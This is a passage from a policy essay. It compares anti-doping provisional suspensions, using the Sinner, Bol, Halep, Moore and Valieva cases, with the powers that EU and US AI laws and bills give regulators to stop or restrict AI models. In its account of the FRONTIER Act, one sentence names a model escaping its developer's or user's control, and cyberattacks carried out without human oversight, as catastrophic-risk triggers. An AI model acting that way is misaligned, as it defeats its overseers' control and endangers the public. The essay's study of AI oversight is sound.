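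Sinner explained that his physiotherapist, Giacomo Naldi, had cut his own finger with a scalpel on 3 March. Two days later Sinner's fitness coach, Umberto Ferrara, recommended Trofodermin, a healing spray containing clostebol that Ferrara had bought over the counter in Italy. Naldi sprayed his finger every morning until 13 March and massaged Sinner with bare hands every day during that time. Sinner had a skin condition that left small cuts and sores on his back and feet. He had asked about the bandage on the first evening, and Naldi had truthfully answered that he was not using anything on the cut.

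For the first application, Hovell had Sinner's evidence, a statement from the laboratory and written arguments from both sides. For the second, he also had a research article that the laboratory supplied. According to the ITIA's *Independent tribunal rules No Fault or Negligence* (2024), the agency consulted scientific experts, who found the explanation credible, and it did not oppose either application. This was probably the main reason the decisions were quick. Had the ITIA contested the explanation, Hovell would have had to choose between rival accounts without hearing a witness.

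On the second application, Hovell was "comfortably satisfied" that a finding of No Fault would probably eliminate any ban. The 2021 Code does not list that ground, but he was applying the tennis programme's own rules. The second ground in the 2027 Code will let athletes in every sport make the same argument.

The Independent Tribunal dated the second decision 20 April in one paragraph of its ruling and 24 April in another. The earlier date is almost certainly right. When Sinner later accepted a three-month ban, WADA gave him credit for four days already served, as China Daily (2025) reported. He had been suspended for one day from 4 to 5 April, and a second suspension from 17 to 20 April adds three more. If it had lasted until 24 April, the total would be eight. The end date of the ban also fits, since three months from 9 February 2025 would have run to 8 May, and his ban ended four days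 earlier, on 4 May.

### From release to settlement

The ITIA kept investigating after Sinner's return. It held ten interviews with him and his team, and charged him on 30 May. It also consulted three scientists, two of whom did not know whose samples they were discussing. All three thought the massages could explain the results. One, David Cowan, a former head of the London anti-doping laboratory, called the explanation "entirely plausible" and found no evidence for any other.

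By the hearing on 15 August, the two sides agreed on most of the facts and mainly disputed the law. A comment in the Code rules out No Fault when an athlete's personal physician or trainer administers a banned substance without telling the athlete. The tribunal decided that the comment could cover a physiotherapist, but that accidentally transferring a trace of spray during a massage did not count as administering it. On 19 August it found that Sinner bore No Fault. He lost his results, ranking points and prize money from Indian Wells, but kept those from the eight later tournaments, including the French Open and Wimbledon.

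WADA appealed to CAS in late September. In a statement carried in ABC News' *Top-ranked Jannik Sinner has steroid case appealed by the World Anti-Doping Agency*, WADA argued that the finding of No Fault was wrong under the rules and asked for a ban of one to two years. It did not ask CAS to disqualify any more results. CAS (2025) scheduled the hearing to start on 16 April 2025.

The hearing never took place because WADA and Sinner agreed on 15 February to a three-month ban. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *Tennis world No. 1 Jannik Sinner gets 3-month ban* (2025), WADA accepted that he had not meant to cheat, had gained no advantage and had not known about the clostebol, but held him responsible for his team's negligence. Sinner had argued before the tribunal, relying on a CAS ruling in Maria Sharapova's case, that an athlete should answer only for his own care in choosing, instructing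 and supervising people. CAS did not rule on this argument because the parties settled. ITIA (2025) said the three-month outcome "was only possible by agreement between WADA and the player".

Hovell's forecast matched the August ruling but not the final result. The facts he relied on held up, and WADA itself accepted them. It was still uncertain how much of a team's carelessness counts against the player under the rules, and a chair with a few days and written submissions is badly placed to settle that.

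Even so, releasing Sinner seems to have been a less harmful mistake than keeping him suspended would have been. If the suspension had lasted from 4 April until the tribunal's decision on 19 August, he would have been out for 137 days, about seven weeks longer than the ban he eventually accepted, and would have missed both the French Open and Wimbledon. But the release also affected when he served the ban. A player who stays suspended has no say in which part of the season he misses, while Sinner's three months in 2025 fell between two Grand Slam tournaments, and he missed neither.

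### Did money and lawyers make the difference?

Other players complained of double standards. Novak Djokovic agreed that there was "a lack of consistency", CBS News reported. Players were angry partly because the public had heard nothing until August, and partly because few athletes could expect to put together a credible application on the day they learned of a positive test.

Karen Moorhouse, the ITIA's chief executive, rejected the charge of favouritism. She wrote in *An introduction from Karen Moorhouse, CEO of the ITIA* (Moorhouse, 2024) that the agency manages cases the same way whatever the player's profile, and that the facts and the science determine how each one unfolds. The ITIA also stressed that any player can ask an independent chair to lift a suspension. Nicolas Zbinden, the lawyer who presented the ITIA's case against Sinner, often works for WADA, including on its successful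 appeal against Valieva, which makes it harder to believe that the ITIA was lenient with a star player.

Her reply answers the accusation that officials bent the rules for Sinner, but it does not fully answer the complaint about money. Athletes with the same right to apply can differ greatly in how well they are able to use it. Sinner had a manager, a physiotherapist and a fitness coach with a degree in pharmaceutical technology, all under contract. A barrister and two solicitors represented him at the August hearing. The tribunal left each side to pay its own costs, so a player who wins still has to pay his lawyers and experts.

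Sinner was also lucky that the evidence was easy to find. The person who had used the spray was with him every day, the spray listed clostebol on the label, and Ferrara had a bank record of the purchase. Even with a good lawyer, an athlete whose positive test came from a contaminated vitamin tablet might need weeks to identify the tablet, and then have to pay a laboratory to prove it was the source.

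Money probably helps a little, then, by letting an athlete search for the source quickly and present the findings well. Because the 2027 Code makes suspension immediate, each day of that search now does her more harm. The first application should be cheaper than an appeal, since she makes it to her own organisation. If WADA or an international federation is a party to an appeal at CAS, the case is heard in English or French unless all parties agree otherwise, so a national-level athlete who speaks neither may have to pay for translation to use her new right of appeal.

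## What have wrong suspensions and wrong releases cost?

Anyone who decides whether an athlete may compete before the verdict is predicting the verdict, and the prediction can be wrong in two ways. An organisation can suspend an athlete whom a tribunal later clears, or bans for less time than she has already missed, or it can let an athlete compete whom a tribunal later bans. Either mistake can happen even when officials follow the rules exactly. The cases of Peter Bol, Simona Halep, Tara Moore and Kamila Valieva, which all began under the 2021 rules, include both kinds.

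### Peter Bol's six weeks

Bol, an Australian 800-metre runner, gave a urine sample out of competition in October 2022, according to the BBC's *Peter Bol has provisional doping ban for EPO lifted after B sample*. In January 2023 he learned that a laboratory had reported synthetic EPO in the A sample. Sport Integrity Australia, the national anti-doping agency, says the Code then required Athletics Australia, the sport's national governing body, to suspend him.

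Bol asked for the B sample analysis, and the result was "atypical", which Athletics Australia's *Provisional suspension of Peter Bol lifted* describes as neither negative nor positive. It did not confirm the A result, so the suspension had to end. The Express Tribune's *Bol has doping suspension lifted* (2023) dates this to 14 February. He had been suspended for at most six weeks, during which he could not compete, train with a club or national squad, receive funding or use official facilities. No major track championship took place in those weeks, but the same mistake in July or August could have kept him out of a world or Olympic final.

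Sport Integrity Australia kept investigating after his return. It sent the samples to another accredited laboratory and another EPO expert. The experts disagreed about whether the sample was positive, and the A sample that had started the case ended up with a negative report. The agency closed the case, and WADA committed to reviewing how laboratories handle EPO.

The B sample check worked quickly in Bol's case, but the dispute was over interpretation, not mixed-up bottles. Bol's specialists read the evidence differently from the laboratory. To test for EPO, a laboratory produces an image of protein bands, and specialists judge whether the pattern looks natural or synthetic. An EPO finding therefore depends more on interpretation than most doping results do, which makes it more like an AI evaluation than it first appears.

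Sport Integrity Australia's closing statement contains neither an apology nor an offer of payment. In it, the agency stresses that it and Athletics Australia followed the Code throughout. Any athlete in Bol's position would find it difficult to get compensation, because the people who suspended Bol had done what the rules required.

### Simona Halep's seventeen months

Halep, a Romanian tennis player and former world number one, tested positive for roxadustat at the US Open on 29 August 2022. Roxadustat is an anaemia medicine that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Her provisional suspension began on 7 October. The ITIA also charged her with doping based on her biological passport. On 22 September 2023, a tribunal found against her on both charges and banned her for four years.

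CAS (2024) cut the ban to nine months on 5 March 2024. The panel accepted that the roxadustat had probably come from a contaminated supplement, and that Halep had been somewhat careless in using it. It dismissed the passport charge. Unlike the tribunal, it considered a private blood sample Halep had given before surgery in September 2022. It also noted that she had publicly ruled out playing again that year, which made the alleged doping less plausible.

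Halep's nine-month ban, counted from 7 October 2022, ended on 6 July 2023, before either side had appealed. By the day of the CAS ruling, she had been out of competition for 515 days, 243 days longer than the ban.

The provisional suspension covered only the first 78 of those 243 days, when she was waiting for the tribunal's decision and missed the 2023 US Open. For the other 165, she was serving the tribunal's four-year ban, which stayed in force during the appeal, and she missed the 2024 Australian Open. A faster decision would have shortened the first period, but only a better decision or a CAS order putting the ban on hold could have prevented the second. She probably missed few matches in the first three months of the suspension, since she had not planned to play then.

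CAS ordered the ITIA to pay Halep 20,000 Swiss francs towards her legal fees and other expenses. The hearing lasted three days and involved many lay and expert witnesses, most of them there in person, so the payment probably covered only part of what she had spent. None of the panel's orders compensates her for the eight months.

The wider grounds in the 2027 Code would probably not have helped her either, because she was partly at fault and the ITIA later sought a ban of four to six years.

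### Tara Moore, cleared and then banned

Moore, a British tennis player, tested positive for two steroids, boldenone and nandrolone, at a tournament in Bogotá in April 2022. According to the ITIA's *Independent tribunal clears Tara Moore and Barbara Gatica* (2023), her provisional suspension began on 27 May. The agency charged her in January 2023, and a tribunal heard the case that December. After she had been suspended for 574 days, it found that the steroids came from contaminated meat and that she bore No Fault.

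The ITIA appealed three weeks later, and CAS (2025) banned her for four years on 15 July 2025. A majority of the panel decided she had not shown that meat could explain the concentration of nandrolone. Judged by that decision, the mistake was letting her return, although before the appeal her case had looked like a clear wrongful suspension, much worse than Bol's.

The two sides still disagree about whether that decision was right. In the July 2025 edition of *An introduction from Karen Moorhouse, CEO of the International Tennis Integrity Agency*, Moorhouse writes that she knows of no public case in which meat had successfully explained a positive test for nandrolone. Moore's level was 105 nanograms per millilitre. Moorhouse argues that if a tribunal could accept meat as the explanation at that level, athletes could travel to an affected region, dope and blame their food. Moore has always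 denied knowingly taking a banned substance, and the CAS panel was not unanimous.

Her explanation was plausible for the other steroid, boldenone. The same tribunal cleared Barbara Gatica, who had tested positive for boldenone alone at the same tournament. Front Office Sports' *Tennis Pro Sues WTA for $20M* reports that the ITIA later cleared three more players who had tested positive for boldenone in Colombia, again attributing the results to meat.

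Moorhouse attributes most of the delay before the first hearing to Moore's requests for more time. Moore could have had an earlier hearing, but probably with weaker evidence.

Tara Moore was then free to play for 571 days, almost exactly as long as she had been barred from playing. She ranked 77th in the world in doubles in 2022, according to Federalna's *Američki sud odbacio tužbu britanske teniserke protiv WTA* (2026). When CAS banned her, she ranked 187th in doubles and 864th in singles, according to NBC Sports' *British tennis player Tara Moore is banned for 4 years*.

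The interruption also delayed the end of her ban. CAS started the four years on the day of its ruling and gave her credit for the time she had already been suspended, so she can return in December 2027. Had she stayed suspended from May 2022 until the ruling, the ban would have ended in May 2026. She was able to play for 19 months between the suspension and the ban, but her ban will end 19 months later as a result, when she is in her mid-thirties.

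Moore sought damages from the Women's Tennis Association (WTA), which runs the professional women's tour, rather than from the ITIA. She claimed about $20 million because the tour had failed to warn players about meat in Bogotá. Ubitennis' *Banned British Player Tara Moore Suing WTA For $20M* reports that her lawyers argued the WTA had issued such warnings for other places. An arbitrator rejected the claim in November 2025, and in September 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to overturn that result, according to *Tara Moore's $20 Million Fight With the WTA Ends in New York* (Cashmill, 2026). A claim over the suspension itself would have faced a simpler objection after July 2025, since CAS had decided that she deserved more time out.

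The American sprinter Erriyon Knighton had a similar reversal. According to Xinhua's *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld* (2026), he tested positive in March 2024 for a trace of the steroid trenbolone. A US tribunal blamed contaminated oxtail and found No Fault. The US Anti-Doping Agency accepted the ruling, but WADA and World Athletics contested it, and CAS banned him for four years. In early December 2026, WADA announced that Switzerland's federal court had dismissed his appeal.

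### How Kamila Valieva came to skate in Beijing

Valieva was 15 when she gave a sample at the Russian championships in St Petersburg on 25 December 2021. The Stockholm laboratory took 44 days to report that the sample contained trimetazidine. The Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) blamed staff shortages at the laboratory during the pandemic, while WADA pointed out that RUSADA had not marked the sample as a priority. By the time the report arrived on 7 February 2022, Valieva had skated twice in the Olympic team event, and the Russian team had finished first.

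RUSADA suspended her on 8 February, and its disciplinary committee lifted the suspension the next day. The International Olympic Committee (IOC), WADA and the International Skating Union (ISU) asked the temporary CAS division at the Games to reinstate it. Three arbitrators refused on 14 February, the day before the women's event began, and published their reasons on 17 February.

The arbitrators started from her age. The Code treats athletes under 16 as "protected persons", who can qualify for a reduced penalty, sometimes only a reprimand, without proving how the drug got into their bodies. The arbitrators noted that the Code had special rules for them on proof and penalties, but none on provisional suspension. They thought it inconsistent that a child who might receive only a reprimand should automatically miss the Olympics. They concluded that the drafters had left a gap, and filled it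 by treating her suspension as optional.

Once the suspension was optional, the arbitrators could weigh fairness and the harm to each side. If Valieva was suspended and later cleared, she could not get back her chance to compete at the Beijing Olympics. She had not tested positive at the Games. The late report of her earlier positive test was not her fault, and it left her only days to prepare a defence.

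WADA objected that the Code makes no exception to mandatory suspension for protected persons, and that the panel had declined to apply the Code as written. WADA's argument about the text is stronger than the panel's, because when drafters write special rules for children in only some articles, the natural reading is that the general rule covers the rest. The arbitrators' point about fairness is harder to dismiss, because an Olympic athlete who learns of a positive test in the middle of the Games has almost no chance to meet the burden of proof the Code puts on her.

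The sports bodies tried to limit the damage. The IOC said it would hold no medal ceremony for the team event, and none for the women's event if Valieva finished in the top three. The ISU agreed to admit a 25th skater to the final round so that Valieva would not take another skater's place. She led after the first round, fell repeatedly in the second and came fourth, so the women's ceremony went ahead.

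### Two years to a ruling, and longer to the medals

RUSADA's disciplinary committee decided in December 2022 that Valieva had broken the rules but bore No Fault. It did not notify the other parties of its reasons until late January 2023, according to the timeline CAS published with its award. RUSADA itself appealed, as did WADA and the ISU. CAS held five days of hearings between September and November.

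CAS decided Kamila Valieva's case on 29 January 2024. Its *Kamila Valieva is found to have committed an anti-doping rule violation* (2024) explains that she had not contested the violation, so the dispute was about the penalty. To avoid the standard four-year ban, she had to show on the balance of probability that she had not doped intentionally, and she failed. The panel said this test is the same for a protected person as for an adult. It banned her for four years from 25 December 2021 and disqualified all her results from that date.

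The 2022 arbitrators were deciding a different question and had a few days' worth of evidence. Still, the later ruling weakens their main premise. They reasoned from the light penalties available to children, but a child can receive those penalties only after intent is ruled out.

CAS left the Olympic rankings to the sports bodies. The next day the ISU took away the 20 points Valieva had earned for her team. This put the United States first with 65 and Japan second with 63. The Russians dropped from 74 to 54 and into third, one point ahead of Canada.

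Canada argued that every skater who had finished behind Valieva should move up a place and gain a point, which would have put its team above the Russians. The Russians wanted their first place back. CAS had registered four appeals by 26 February 2024, according to the skating website Golden Skate. It rejected the challenges that summer, and the American and Japanese skaters received their medals on 7 August 2024, at the Summer Olympics in Paris, after waiting two and a half years.

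The team medals would have been just as late if the arbitrators had kept Valieva out, because the team event was over before anyone had suspended her. The delay began with the slow laboratory report and grew because the case was slow too. The arbitrators' decision to let her skate affected only the women's event, in which she won no medal.

### What disqualification can and cannot repair

Disqualification lets officials correct the record by taking back titles, medals, ranking points and prize money, as CAS ordered for Valieva's results and for Halep's results between her positive test and her suspension. It works best in sports where athletes perform separately, because officials can delete one score and keep the others. Even then, deleting a score may not settle who deserves the vacated place, as the Canadians found.

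Results in knockout sports are harder to correct. If Moore beat an opponent in the first round of a tournament in 2024, no later ruling could give that opponent a second-round match, or the ranking points and prize money she might have won in it.

The American and Japanese skaters eventually got their medals at a ceremony, but not in Beijing while the event was still fresh. They may also have missed sponsorship that goes to new Olympic champions, though the amount would be hard to prove. The release may not have helped Valieva much either. The arbitrators wanted to spare her the irreparable harm of missing the Games, but her performance collapsed in front of a worldwide audience and she later lost her Olympic results.

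A wrongly suspended athlete has no remedy comparable to disqualification, which can cancel the results of an athlete wrongly allowed to compete. Credit for time served can only shorten a ban, so it does not help an athlete like Bol, who never received one. Halep's credit covered her nine-month ban, but the other 243 days of her suspension went uncompensated.

From 2027, an organisation that wrongly closes a case without the Independent Review Expert's support will have to reimburse the parties who appealed. The *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* describes no matching payment to an athlete suspended in error. This gives a cautious organisation one more reason to keep cases open and athletes suspended.

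### How long the cases took

Of the four contested cases below, only Jannik Sinner's met WADA's six-month guideline for a first decision. His case ended in a settlement. The days run from the start of each athlete's first suspension.

| Athlete | Days to first decision | Days to final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sinner | 137 | 317 |
| Valieva | 309 | 720 |
| Halep | 350 | 515 |
| Moore | 574 | 1,145 |

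Famous cases with expensive experts are likely to be slower than most, so these figures are weak evidence about the typical athlete. The comparison of India, Canada and New Zealand is broader and also found long waits in some cases, particularly for Indian athletes with lawyers. But the table does show how much time an appeal can add. Sport's six-month target covers only the first decision, and in all four cases the final outcome came at least five months after that decision.

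### Why 0.6 per cent is not the error rate

From 2021 to 2024, WADA counted fewer than 19 No Fault findings a year in about 3,000 cases, or about 0.6 per cent. This is the rate of No Fault findings, so a defender of mandatory suspension can't use it to show that the system suspends the wrong person about once in 160 cases.

Bol and Halep were suspended for longer than they deserved, yet neither received a No Fault finding, because Bol's case ended without a violation and CAS found Halep slightly at fault. Moore and Valieva did receive No Fault findings from their first tribunals, in the years that WADA counted, but CAS later banned both for four years. If WADA counted those first decisions, the 0.6 per cent includes Moore and Valieva but leaves out Bol and Halep.

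The total of 3,000 is also the wrong denominator for a rate of wrongful suspension, because it covers all the cases WADA reviewed, including some in which suspension would have been optional. Calculating that rate would require the number of athletes suspended and a comparison of each one's time out with the final penalty. WADA does not provide either figure alongside its No Fault count.

Some athletes did nothing wrong but cannot prove it. An athlete who threw away the contaminated tablets months ago probably cannot show where the drug came from, and her ban will go into the statistics as a correct result. WADA accepts that such cases can occur. From 2027, an athlete who cannot identify the source may have a four-year ban halved if reliable scientific evidence shows that the test result was incompatible with intentional use.

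Panels can also err in the athlete's favour. In the guide, WADA complains that hearing panels have reached "inconsistent or problematic results" on contamination, mainly at first instance, and that many athletes who doped use contamination as an excuse. Some of the 19 findings a year may therefore be too generous. WADA can appeal against those it disagrees with, but it depends on the same evidence about meat, tablets and skin creams that persuaded the first panel.

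Knowing how often the B sample fails to confirm the A sample, and how often officials lift a suspension early, would also help in judging the system. WADA calls a contradictory B sample a "rare circumstance" but gives no number. The rate of early release under the old rules would be a poor guide to the future because the 2027 Code widens the grounds for release and gives every athlete an appeal to CAS.

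The 2027 Code will produce somewhat better data. Article 14.4 requires each organisation to publish an annual anonymous list of its No Fault decisions, with the sport, the substance, the rule broken and whether anyone appealed. The list does not have to include how long each athlete had been suspended.

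## Which AI laws and treaty proposals allow a stop before a final decision?

The anti-doping rules specify five things before an athlete tests positive: what triggers a provisional suspension, who imposes it, how strong the evidence must be, how long it lasts and where the athlete can challenge it. Few AI laws specify all five. The European Union has real powers, but lawmakers designed them mainly for products that break the rules, and they are awkward to apply to disputes about what a model can do. The United States has a voluntary review scheme, some state laws and several competing bills. Two treaty proposals would go further than any of these, but no government has adopted either.

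### Taking a risky system off the European market

The EU's AI Act assigns AI systems and general-purpose models to different regulators. A system is something people use, such as a medical chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model is the trained network underneath, which may power thousands of systems. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also removes unsafe toys from shops, oversee systems, while the European Commission oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office.

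The procedures described here are from the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, including one that would put the AI Office in charge of many systems built by the same company as the underlying model. Anyone relying on a deadline or on which authority oversees a system should check the current consolidated text.

Suppose the Dutch authority suspects that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, it must evaluate the chatbot once it has "sufficient reason" to think that the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds that the chatbot breaks the Act's requirements, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, usually giving it no more than 15 working days. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority must take provisional measures to ban or restrict the chatbot on the Dutch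 market, or to have it withdrawn or recalled.

The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified under the Act. If another country's authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure is contrary to EU law, Article 81 applies. The Commission consults the Dutch authority and the company, and decides within six months of the original notification. For practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, the two periods are 30 and 60 days. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state has to act against the chatbot; otherwise, the Dutch authority must withdraw the measure. Neither article lifts the Dutch ban while these steps are under way.

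"Provisional" means something different here than in sport, because the Dutch authority has already decided that the chatbot breaks the rules and has given the company a chance to fix the problem. The remaining question is whether the rest of the EU agrees. Only governments and the Commission can object, so a company that disputes the finding has to go to the Dutch courts.

Under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

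Article 82 is the part of the national procedure that comes closest to covering a dispute purely about danger. If a high-risk system meets every requirement but still presents a risk, the authority can order the company to remove the risk. But "high-risk" is a legal category covering uses such as recruitment and medical devices, and it does not automatically include a general chatbot that can give detailed information about virology.

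### The Commission's power over models

Article 93 is the main provision for general-purpose models. It allows the Commission to "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are enforceable, because a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

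The process could start with a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The AI Office can then evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate safeguards during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Most disputes about a capability would probably end this way, with a negotiated restriction and no formal finding about who was right.

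Under Article 93, the Commission can demand risk-reduction measures only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Oddly, the article sets no separate test for the more drastic step of withdrawing the model, beyond the general condition that the request be necessary and appropriate. A court would presumably demand at least as much evidence for withdrawal, since EU law requires official action to be proportionate, but the Act leaves that to the court. The Act also sets no deadline for the Commission to act and no date on which a restriction expires.

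The EU AI Act does not contain a specific power to order interim measures against a model. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission order such measures in urgent cases, based on a prima facie finding that a platform broke the rules. The lack of a similar power in the AI Act may matter less because Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model without first proving a violation. The Commission could do so while the provider was still disputing the evaluation, though it would normally have to hear the provider first.

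A provider could then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The lawsuit would not automatically suspend the restriction, so the provider would have to request temporary relief and show a plausible case, urgent and serious harm, and a balance of interests in its favour. CAS weighs almost the same considerations under Rule R37.

All of this concerns models on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 93 does not expressly give the Commission power to stop a training run.

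### Contesting the systemic-risk label

The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Under Article 52, the provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The Commission rejects the argument if it is too weak.

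The duties probably apply while the Commission is deciding. Article 51 classifies a model as soon as it meets the condition, and nothing in Article 52 suspends the duties while the Commission considers the provider's argument. A lawyer could argue that the classification starts only when the Commission rejects that argument, because under Article 52(3) the model "shall be considered" to carry systemic risk after the rejection. That reading would reward providers for submitting weak arguments, so a court seems unlikely to accept it.

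The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, for example because the model has very many users or unusual abilities. This leaves the provider in a clearer but worse position. The duties follow from the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only for new reasons that have arisen since the decision. It can sue sooner, but the designation stays in force unless the court suspends it.

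The stakes of this dispute over designation are fairly low, however. A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it can keep selling access throughout, so designation is more like extra drug testing than a suspension.

### What the United States has now

In the first week of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI models. According to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order calls on developers to submit these models voluntarily for a 30-day review. Because the review is voluntary, it has very little in common with a provisional suspension. Even when a developer takes part, reviewers who think its model is dangerous cannot use the review to keep the model off the market if the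 developer disagrees.

Later the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing law as formalising what the administration already does. If this is right, American developers could face a stop without a statute that sets out what triggers it, what evidence it requires or how to appeal.

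Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act creates an official who can order a pause while a threshold finding is in dispute. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor dropped that prohibition.

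In these states, a finding that a model has crossed a threshold can still have indirect legal consequences. If a developer's published framework promises not to release a model above a certain threshold without safeguards, the developer violates the law by breaking that promise. But the developer wrote the threshold and usually decides whether the model has crossed it. An outside evaluator who disagrees can complain to the attorney general, who can seek a penalty later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulation through published safety frameworks, which suggests that other states may copy this arrangement.

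### Forty-five days under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill was based on a much longer discussion draft from June. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support, but her version still gives the government power to block dangerous models. The July text gives the most detail on how a temporary stop might work.

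Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons help that people could not get from public sources, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

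The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself can be some way off if the risk already exists. A model that could materially help someone make a biological weapon next year arguably presents that risk today. On this reading, the power covers many disputed findings that a model has crossed a threshold, as well as obvious emergencies.

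An order can cover development, deployment or the company's internal use, in whole or in part. The Secretary could therefore bar one group of customers, switch off one function, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by lightly retraining the model and releasing it under another name.

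The power over development may have a gap. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer might argue that a model still below that figure in its first training run is not yet a frontier model, and that the Secretary has to wait to act.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding or anyone has prepared a technical assessment. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time.

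Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company has until 11 March to ask for an expedited hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and rule by 10 April, and the order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. If it asks on 2 March, the ruling is due by 1 April and the order lapses a week after the ruling, so by 8 April at the latest. The Secretary cannot impose a second provisional order on the same facts, so to keep the model off the market, the Secretary must make the full finding and issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

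A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The company can apply at any time to have either kind of order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill's procedure is more lenient than the World Anti-Doping Code in two respects. First, the burden is on the government. At the hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it, whereas a suspended runner has to show that her case is likely to end well. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Officials use this low standard to suspend a contractor before deciding whether to exclude it for longer.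 Second, the fixed expiry dates rule out an open-ended wait like Tara Moore's.

It is harsher in another respect. The hearing takes place before the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, so the official who stopped the model also decides whether the stop was right. Unlike a suspended runner, who can go to CAS, a developer cannot go to an outside tribunal before a final order, except to argue in court that the law is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court would ever decide whether it was justified.

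After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, whereas CAS hears a doping case afresh. Judges who know little about virology may be wise to defer to specialists on the science, but this means the Secretary's view of the evidence will usually prevail. Suing does not suspend the order. A company that defies it faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully face up to ten years in prison.

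The July bill would also make Section 8 the only route by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Using another law for this purpose would be unlawful unless that law expressly referred to Section 8. This is perhaps the bill's best protection for developers, because the government could otherwise avoid the section's careful procedure by choosing another statute. An official could still cite a different reason, such as foreign access to technology, and argue that the clause did not apply.

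The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had warned that the June draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. By December that approach had lost support. None of the three leading bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

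### Requiring approval, or ordering a halt

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, with licensed private organisations doing the testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new model is available unless the Secretary acts, but under a licensing law, a developer who disputes a threshold finding has to wait for the regulator's approval even if nobody orders a stop. The regulator does not have to prove an emergency or act quickly. Whether that is fair depends heavily on how long the regulator may take and whether the developer can appeal if no decision comes.

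A licence granted before release also can't take account of evidence that turns up later. If evaluators discover a dangerous ability in a model that millions of people already use, the regulator needs the power to suspend the approval. Suspending an approval looks much more like a provisional suspension in anti-doping than granting one does.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with a formal Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious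 and immediate danger". That sounds narrower than the FRONTIER Act's trigger because the danger has to be immediate.

It is also the only one of the three to address the pace of development directly. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop it. Such a limit would bind a company before any evaluator had found anything dangerous, so it could slow a training run without anyone first resolving a dispute over a threshold finding.

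Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the safety standards are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would have to decide which models were too dangerous without them until then. Anti-doping organisations would be in a similar position if they could suspend athletes before WADA had published the Prohibited List. An emergency power may still be worth having early, but orders made before the standards took effect would be unusually easy to dispute.

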